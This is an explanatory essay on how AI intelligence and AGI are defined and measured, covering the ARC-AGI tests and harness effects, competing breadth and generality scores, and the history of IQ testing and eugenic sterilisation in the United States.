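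The puzzles average about three examples each, which limits experience. Chollet wrote most of them by hand so that developers couldn't generate endless practice material, and he kept 200 of them private. To limit the effect of priors, he tried to require only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which they think people have from birth. It includes small numbers, basic geometry such as symmetry, and the idea that objects still exist when hidden. Having read more books therefore shouldn't help someone solve a puzzle about rebounding lines.

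These controls only approximate the formula. Chollet had no measure of each puzzle's generalisation difficulty, and he wasn't sure he had captured core knowledge correctly. He also hadn't shown that scores predict anything outside the test. He suspected some shortcut might solve the puzzles without intelligence, and planned public competitions partly to find out.

### Three versions of the test

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions and has released two more versions. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and kept the format of the original, now called ARC-AGI-1. The new puzzles combine rules in more complex ways and are harder to solve by trying huge numbers of candidate rules until one fits.

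ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with no instructions, in which the player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Chollet had suggested something like this in 2019. He thought a better test would let the test-taker ask for new examples and would measure how much feedback it needed.

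| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | over 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Competition entries had to run on limited computing power, so they can't be compared directly with the large commercial models. Still, for years more data and computing brought only limited progress on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, reports that language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores only reached about 34%. The best score then rose to 55.5% in the 2024 competition. Very small systems also did surprisingly well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one with only 76,000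 adjustable numbers, too few to store much knowledge, that solved 20% to 34% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

But competitors also found ways to practise. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of that year's competition scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 and relied heavily on synthetic data, meaning computer-generated training examples. Chollet had tried to prevent systems from gaining skill this way.

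### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player needs, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. For each level of a game, the human baseline is divided by the player's number of actions, and the result is squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 14 gets about 51% and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Nobody can score more than 100% on a level, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

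The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best performance among ten first-time players. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in making the human score look low, but a baseline set by one of the best players would produce this kind of gap.

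The best AI score at launch was 0.50% in the foundation's revised figures, slightly above the 0.37% that The Decoder first reported. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, lists 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness.

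### What a harness changes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It describes the state of the game to the model, passes the model's action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can see on its next turn. The same model can therefore see much more of its earlier play with one harness than with another.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, and it lost the oldest moves once the record grew too long. A person given only those records would have to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of losing them, and its score on the public games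 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The foundation now reports results from two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The Standard harness lets any model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features the model's maker designed. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting, at a cost of about $26,000. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of about $19,000. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

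Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses and that TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. The like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

A harness can also contain knowledge about the games, which would be another way to gain skill without learning. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the settings and costs are reported clearly.

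The adapter's memory features seem fair by that rule. In Chollet's formal account, a learner has an internal state that it updates after every turn, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning removes part of the learner. The human testers also kept their memories between moves. The adapter is therefore the more reasonable choice for comparing Astra with people, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

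Strands Agents has since claimed a similar result for an older model using its own harness. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If it holds up on unfamiliar games, much of the apparent gap between Opus 5 and Astra was due to memory.

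### What a near-perfect score shows

Astra's result is good evidence that it learns new games from little experience. With the adapter at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is an easier human standard than the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games, and acknowledges that this didn't happen. Astra also wrote compact notes on each game's rules and used them to plan its moves.

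However, Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, and an action count covers only experience, so the test can't detect how much a model practised on similar games beforehand. The quick learner and the prepared system in the table above would get the same score on it. Restricting the games to core knowledge doesn't prevent this, because a player may already know more than the games require.

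Some evidence suggests that this matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used and provides no direct evidence about Astra.

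People have priors too. Many of the testers had presumably played video games before, and everyone starts with whatever evolution has built into the brain. Chollet considered it impractical to measure prior knowledge in full, so he recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. Astra needs few actions in an unfamiliar game, but its priors differ from the testers', so we can't say that it is more intelligent than they are by Chollet's definition.

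ARC Prize releases a harder test whenever models master the old one, which critics could also call moving the goalposts, but its definition of AGI has mostly stayed the same. The foundation describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to what Chollet wrote in 2019. It says it looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and hopes to close that gap. Low scores on a new version are unsurprising because its designers chose tasks that models fail. It would be a better sign of progress if the designers could no longer find such tasks.

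The meaning of "efficiently" has changed more. In 2019 Chollet deliberately left computing power, time and energy out of his definition, though he accepted that other definitions could include them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now says that true intelligence means solving problems "with minimal resources", and plots scores against cost. People are still far ahead by that standard. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, and it estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. These costs don't affect Astra's intelligence under the 2019 formula.

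The next test may depart further from the original definition. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Most people have never improved an AI system, so failing such a test wouldn't show that a model lacked an ability ordinary people have.

OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the AGI era, but ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" and that saturating the benchmark was not "proof of achieving AGI". It had said the same about saturation when it launched the test. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world often has neither.

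### A slow learner who can do everything

Someone could accept all of Chollet's points about learning and still deny that efficiency is part of intelligence. One system might need 100,000 examples to learn any new job but eventually do every job perfectly, while another learns from 3 examples but never gets beyond 80%. If we need the jobs done and have plenty of examples, the slow learner is more useful. Its slowness seems to be a practical drawback rather than a lack of intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter regarded the amount of computing an agent uses.

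Chollet's paper gives no clear ranking of the two learners. With the figures in the table, perfect skill would raise the slow learner's result only from 0.1 to 0.125, far below the quick learner's 0.8. But Chollet says that it isn't meaningful to compare the efficiency of systems that reach very different levels of skill. He recommends choosing a level that both can reach and comparing how much experience each needs to reach it. The quick learner needs less experience to reach 80%, but the comparison can't be made above that level because the two learners don't both reach it.

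His best reply is that a slow learner often can't do everything. Doctors facing a new disease may have only forty patients to learn from, and a robot that needs 100,000 falls to learn to use a staircase will break before it learns. When examples are scarce or mistakes do serious damage, slow learning leads to failure, and failures count against an agent under the success definition. Slow learners already score lower to some extent under Legg and Hutter's formula, because an agent that takes too long to learn misses rewards that it can't earn later. Efficient learning is therefore part of success wherever the tasks are new and experience is limited, and it is a separate virtue only where examples are plentiful, as they are in chess.

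The disagreement is harder to resolve for a system that never needs to learn. Suppose a machine has every skill built in, including the skills for jobs that don't exist yet. Legg and Hutter would rate it very highly, but Chollet's formula would give it zero because it has nothing left to learn. That result is strange, since few people would call a machine unintelligent if it could cure a new disease on its first day.

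Chollet can reply that no developer could build this machine, since nobody knows in advance what skills the future will require. He also never claimed to have found the only correct definition. He wanted a target that would lead researchers towards machines that adapt, and for that purpose it makes sense to give no credit for skills the developers supplied. A hospital choosing a system to read X-rays, by contrast, needs to know how often the system is right. The number of X-rays it trained on matters only if the hospital will later ask it to read something new.

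## Scoring AI systems by the breadth of what they can do

On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, which had just scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one of two harnesses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society (2026) points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

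Huang had made the same claim in March, using a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang answered "I think it's now", but added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. He put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. A program could meet Fridman's definition once with a lucky app, so the definition is a poor guide to breadth. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, noted at the time that AGI has no universally accepted definition.

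Fortune (2026) reports that after the September post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, since he promised 400,000 more of the chips his company sells, on the same day that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The incentive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

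### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. These tests have little in common. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce something its designers can't explain by its design. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do.

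The only evidence the AGI Society could cite for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test came from earlier GPT models. OpenAI had published results for Astra on many other tests, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working from a command line). These results are evidence of breadth, but researchers haven't agreed on how many such tests a system must pass, or how well.

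OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several, so anyone who claims that AGI has arrived has to specify which system has the abilities.

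Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports Marcus's reply that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Marcus then pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet. They consider success at eight or more to be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Some of the tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, but three require a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy discovery. A system has to achieve at least one of these three to reach eight. Hardly any person could do that, so the test is too strict for anyone who takes AGI to mean matching an ordinary person.

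Forrester, a consultancy, criticises Marcus for turning to the ten tasks and agrees with Huang that AGI is here. It says Astra meets the definition it published 13 months earlier for the lowest of four stages of AGI. Forrester admits that current models don't adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would. Forrester and Marcus reached opposite verdicts on the same model largely because they used different lists of requirements.

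### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Eleven months before Huang's post, Marcus had co-authored a more detailed definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult". They measure versatility with a list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. The theory is a version of the hierarchy with *g* at the top and broad and narrow abilities below it.

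One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built their list of ten from the rest. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
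| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that gives an integral the value 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
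| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Pick the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The main gap is long-term memory storage, the ability that lets a new employee remember on Tuesday what you explained on Monday. Both models scored zero on it. GPT-5 had perfect marks in mathematics but almost no ability to keep new information, a combination not found in any healthy adult.

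In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a model that was more than a year old when Huang wrote his post, and there is no official score for Astra. Anyone could produce one by testing the model by hand on the tasks the definition describes. Because assessors choose their own questions, the test is harder to train for than a fixed set of questions, but two assessors may get different scores.

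Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI, which requires full marks on every ability however the abilities are weighted. But their claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way there depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics were worth 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 equally, GPT-5 would have scored 74%.

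Whether a system scores 100% still depends on which tasks are on the list and what earns full marks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, counts it as a strength of this definition that its proponents can't revise the list of abilities to suit themselves. But it notes that they still decide how to adapt tests made for people, how to weight the abilities, and under what conditions to test a model's memory. For example, a model might pass the shopping-list task by saving notes and rereading them the next day, and the assessor would have to decide whether the notes count as the model's memory.

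A score of 100% may also be a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover the Congress of Vienna, Iran's Guardian Council, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss some of these, and some can't keep a beat, so a system could match most such people overall and still score below 100%.

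### When strengths hide a missing ability

A system could score 57% by being mediocre at everything, or by being excellent at some things and hopeless at others. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Fourati thinks a system with no long-term memory shouldn't count as general, however good it is at mathematics.

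His alternative uses a family of averages. To find one, raise each score *s* to a power *p*, take the ordinary average of the results, and then raise that to the power 1/*p*:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count more heavily. A system that scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another averages 0.5 when *p* is 1 but 0.18 when *p* is −1. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, which gives 0.3. A system that scores 0.5 on both abilities gets 0.5 for every value of *p*.

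Fourati then averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (He uses 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give.) GPT-5 still scores much higher than GPT-4, but it looks much further from AGI than it did at 58%.

Some of this reduction comes from how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but using one hundredth instead would have given about 39%. No test of memory is accurate to one part in a million, though Fourati regards the replacement value as the smallest competence a test could detect.

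Fourati also argues that 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, whereas 58% is not. This is weak support, because the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things on different scales and could be close by coincidence.

The strongest support for Fourati's approach is that a missing ability can ruin performance on tasks that seem to depend on other abilities. People rely on working memory when they reason, for example, and on long-term memory when they learn. But a missing ability doesn't always mean a lack of general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he had an above-average IQ of 112. Few people would say that he had lost most of his intelligence. Still, he needed care for the rest of his life, which gives anyone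 who defines intelligence by success in many environments a reason to side with Fourati.

### Achievement and intelligence

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai object to counting trained performance as intelligence, however broad it is. Their paper *Defining intelligence* (2024) defines intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. In the operational version of this definition, the goal is a standardised task with objectively correct answers. The test-taker must not have seen the task before, and ideally shouldn't know what type of question to expect.

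Gignac and Szodorai think that most AI results are evidence of what they call artificial achievement, or artificial expertise, rather than artificial intelligence. Their reason is that developers train a system for the kind of task on which they later test it. Similarly, a student who memorises the answers to last year's exam and then gets full marks on it has achieved something, but her result doesn't show how she would handle a new problem.

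Their objection applies to the scores above, because GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which depend heavily on what the model had already learned. But it earned 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 had earned 0. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the reasoning tasks so that learned habits alone wouldn't be enough to solve them, although they couldn't rule out that the model had trained on similar tasks.

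This resembles Chollet's complaint that developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, but Gignac and Szodorai criticise his definition too. They think learning is only one part of intelligence, and that it is more precise to ask whether a task is new to the system than how far the system has to generalise. They also object to Legg and Hutter's definition because an agent could achieve goals in a wide range of environments that are all familiar to it.

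Novelty is hard to apply as a requirement because it comes in degrees. You have probably never read this exact sentence, but reading it isn't a novel task. A language model may have trained on so much text that even its developers can't say which questions are new to it. Gignac and Szodorai's own example of an objectively scored item is a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", which people usually answer from memory. If vocabulary belongs in tests of human intelligence, Gignac and Szodorai need to explain why a model's stored knowledge counts only as achievement.

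They also define intelligence by the most someone can do, because people don't always use the ability they have. In one study they cite, people's intelligence correlated at only about 0.45 with how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. If the same rule applies to AI, testers should use the conditions in which a model does best. That would favour Astra's score of 99.9% over the 62.7% it got with the other harness, as long as the harness used for the higher score isn't itself solving the games.

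### General factors across AI models

Gignac and Szodorai describe AGI by analogy with *g*, as whatever the performances of many AI systems have in common. Researchers can look for such a factor by giving many models the same tests and analysing the correlations between scores, as Spearman did with schoolchildren.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor fitted the scores. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, but the gains shrank as size increased. They left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or achievement.

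Other researchers have found more than one factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The results depend partly on which models and tests the researchers include. Many published models are modified copies of one another, so they are less independent than the people in Spearman's samples.

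Positive correlations are unsurprising when the models differ greatly in size and training. A bigger model trained on more text is usually better at many things. Kearns's finding that the dominant factor looked like a proxy for size fits this explanation. If there are thousands of separate skills, a larger model might have learned more of them, which would produce a general factor without any single ability behind it.

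Researchers can train copies of one model on different skills and see whether the training helps with unrelated tasks, which is a more direct test than they can run on people. A general factor found by comparing models can't show whether training on one skill improves others. It also can't show that AGI has arrived, because it compares Astra with other models and not with a fixed standard.

### Generality without intelligence

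Dhar and colleagues would avoid these questions by dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring generality instead. They argue that tests of intelligence are a poor guide to how useful a model is. In their charts, models that score higher on the ARC puzzles do not always score higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They report a similar mismatch with practical tests, including one on picking out names and other items from text.

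This mismatch is a reason not to choose a customer-service model by its puzzle score, but it is weaker evidence against intelligence as such. Dhar and colleagues show the mismatch in charts of selected models and don't give a correlation. People may also vote for an answer because they like its tone, so even a perfect test of reasoning wouldn't predict the votes exactly.

Some researchers start from a model's average success across tasks. They argue that using more tasks makes the average more reliable, and that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. An average over 100 independent tasks would then be about ten times as precise as a result on a single task.

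In the final formula of their argument, the error also shrinks as the number of questions per task grows, which would make 100 tasks with 100 questions each as good as 10,000 tasks. But an earlier line includes error that comes only from the choice of tasks, and extra questions can't reduce it. For example, if we want to know how well a system plays games in general, even ten thousand chess problems can't make up for not testing it on other games.

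Dhar and colleagues also explain why an average isn't enough. Two systems can both average 50% on tasks spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10, even if one solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder, while the other solves a random half of the tasks at every level. The first is far more predictable, because it will succeed at a task of difficulty 3, whereas the second might fail at even the easiest task.

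They therefore add the measure 1/*S*, where *S* is how scattered a system's successes are. For the system that solves every task up to difficulty 5, the average difficulty of the tasks it solves is 2.5. Adding up the squared distances from 2.5 over the range from 0 to 5 gives 125/12, or about 10.4. *S* is the square root of that, 3.23, so 1/*S* is 0.31.

The same steps give a generality of only 0.11 for a system that solves every task from difficulty 0 to 10. This stronger system scores lower because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty, which the formula counts as scatter.

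Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021. Let *C* be the system's capability, which is the area under its curve of success against difficulty, and let *H* be the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. Their formulas are:

spread = √(C × (2H − C))

generality = 1 / spread

A system that solves everything up to 5 has a *C* of 5 and an *H* of 2.5. Since 2*H* − *C* is 0, its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. A system that solves everything up to 10 has a *C* of 10 and an *H* of 5, so its spread is also 0. Failures on easy tasks raise *H* above half of *C* and increase the spread. The two measures can be compared on four systems:

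| System | Average success | Generality, Dhar and colleagues | Generality, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves only the easier half | 50% | 0.31 | Infinite |
| Solves only the harder half | 50% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Solves a random half at every level | 50% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Solves everything | 100% | 0.11 | Infinite |

The harder-half system also shows that Dhar and colleagues' formula shares a flaw they find in averages. They object that an average can give the same score to a system that fails only on trivial tasks and one that fails only on the hardest. Their formula gives those two systems the same generality because it ignores where on the difficulty scale the successes lie. This doesn't undermine their argument for measuring how success varies with difficulty, and they could adopt the 2021 measure and keep the rest of their proposal.

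### Does more capable mean more general?

Researchers can check whether capable systems are also general by measuring capability and generality separately. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, asked this about AI competitions, where a program might win by excelling at some tasks while neglecting others. He compared this possibility to Spearman's disputed claim that *g* accounts for less of the difference among very able people than among less able ones.

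The 2021 study found little sign of such a decline. Among 496 people who solved 23 maze puzzles, capability and generality were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03). Among 48 people who completed series of letters, the more capable tended to be more general (correlation 0.36). Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well on the letter series but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series with that kind of pattern but failed easy ones with a different pattern.

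These results depend on how the researchers measure difficulty. In one test, 419 programs sorted irises into three species by their petal and sepal measurements. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first treated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. By that standard, the most general program was a decision tree that used probabilities. They then scored the same programs on the same flowers but treated a flower as difficult if it took many yes-or-no questions to identify, and a different kind of program came first.

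The measure also can't show that a test consists only of chess problems. Someone has to decide which tasks to include before it can show how broad an AI's abilities are.

### Who chooses the tasks

OpenAI leaves much of the choice of tasks to the labour market. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This spares AI researchers from making up the list themselves, and wages are evidence that people want the work done. But wages leave out a great deal. Parents usually earn nothing for looking after a toddler, though nurseries are paid for the same work. And if the list always follows the current market, a task can drop off it because machines succeed at it. Offices once employed people to do calculations by hand, but that skill lost most of its market value once machines could do it cheaply.

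Hendrycks and colleagues exclude economic value because they want to measure the abilities that educated people commonly have, not specialised professional knowledge. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without meeting theirs, or the reverse. One that did most paid jobs better than people but couldn't keep a musical beat would score below 100% on their scale, while one that scored 100% might not know enough to audit a bank.

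"A Definition of AGI" leaves out movement and touch so that it measures the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". It applies this rule inconsistently. Three of its 100 points are for the quality of a model's synthesised voice, and one of its speed tasks is moving a mouse pointer. Vision and hearing together are worth 20 points, but touch is worth none.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives the body far more importance. Its formula for generality gives half the weight to reasoning and language and half to sensorimotor ability (sensing and moving), so a system without a body could never score more than 50%. If GPT-5's 57% were used as its score for the cognitive half and it scored zero on the other half, its total would be 28.5%.

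In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), Melanie Mitchell notes that AI companies have narrowed their goal to "cognitive" tasks, and that many people who study biological intelligence doubt that cognition can be separated in this way. They think much of human intelligence grows out of physical and emotional experience and depends on other people and a shared culture. The ability to understand and cooperate with others may contribute more to a person's success than individual problem-solving. Mitchell's objection would remain even if researchers added physical tasks to the list.

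Defenders of the success definition can answer that it doesn't matter where an ability comes from. If some kinds of thinking require a body, systems without bodies will fail tasks that require that thinking and score lower. Astra's results in mathematics also suggest that a lot of difficult thinking is possible without a body. This is a good reply as long as the test includes those tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues include a few, such as choosing the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. That task belongs to a group worth 2 points out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 0 on that group. Under their weights, a system that failed at all such reasoning could still score 98%, although it wouldn't count as AGI.

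Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart surveyed definitions of AGI in *Unsocial intelligence* (2024). They found that the definitions rest on incompatible values, and that proponents of these definitions often present choices about what to value as purely technical. OpenAI's emphasis on paid work is one such choice, and so is leaving the body out of a definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to take part in these choices, especially those the current definitions exclude.

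Wider participation could make it harder for a company to choose the tasks its own product does best, but it wouldn't produce a single correct list, because nurses, engineers and parents value different abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the smaller demand that proponents disclose their choices. Huang and Brockman would have had to name a list of tasks and a passing score before anyone could check their claims about Astra.

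## Intelligence scores used to sort and judge people

Psychologists chose lists of tasks for people and added up the results long before anyone scored an AI system. Schools used the totals to assign children to classes, state institutions used them to decide who could have children, and courts in the United States used them to decide whom the state could execute. Critics of defining intelligence as success at many tasks cite this history when they argue that a measure of success easily becomes a judgment of people.

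### From Paris schools to Virginia's sterilisation law

In 1904 the French government set up a commission on pupils who needed special teaching. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published a test to identify these pupils in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, starting with following a lighted match with the eyes and ending with explaining the difference between abstract words such as "weariness" and "sadness". Binet and Simon tried to avoid tasks that depended on schooling, because they wanted to separate children who had trouble learning from children who had lacked good teaching.

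Binet and Simon wrote that their test put children in a rough order but didn't measure intelligence as a ruler measures length. Binet later protested against the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought a child's intelligence could never increase, and he recommended exercises to improve attention and memory.

Henry Goddard, who ran the research laboratory at a New Jersey institution for people with intellectual disabilities, brought the test to the United States in 1908. He believed that intelligence was a single, inherited quantity. He used the test to give people a mental age, the age at which a typical child does as well as they do, and he invented the word "moron" for adults with a mental age between 8 and 12. He wanted the state to stop them from having children, mainly by keeping them in institutions. His best-known evidence was a family history, *The Kallikak Family* (1912), but his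 assistants had diagnosed many of the relatives, some of them long dead, from appearance or hearsay.

Lewis Terman of Stanford University published a longer version of Binet's test, the Stanford–Binet, in 1916. He reported results as an intelligence quotient (IQ), which was mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical eight-year-old had an IQ of 80. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) points out that Binet had not designed his test for fine rankings, whereas Terman expected the new one to show that educated white men deserved their place at the top. Terman predicted that testers would find "enormously significant racial differences", and he worried about the birth rate of people he considered inferior.

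Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, drew similar racial conclusions from the army's wartime tests in a 1923 book. He later created the SAT, a college admissions test. Cave writes that Brigham's work contributed to stricter immigration laws, although historians disagree about how much the tests influenced Congress. Brigham eventually admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

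In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let state institutions sterilise people they considered "feeble-minded" by heredity. Officials chose Carrie Buck, a teenager who had just had a baby, for a test case. On the Stanford–Binet test, she scored a mental age of nine and her mother just under eight. The baby was too young to test, but a social worker testified that the child did not look quite normal. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court approved the sterilisation by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

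The historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck had made normal progress at school, and that her own lawyer had worked with the people who wanted to sterilise her. Buck said she had become pregnant after a rape. Her daughter once made the school honour roll. The officials were therefore probably wrong about the family's abilities. An accurate test would not have justified the sterilisation either, because a low score doesn't show that the cause is hereditary, and even a hereditary disability doesn't give the state a right to sterilise anyone.

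### A score with a margin of error

American courts now also use low scores to protect people. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The Court restated its reasons in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). People who find it harder to reason, learn from experience and control their impulses are less to blame for what they do, and the threat of execution is less likely to deter them. They are also more likely to confess falsely and less able to help their lawyers.

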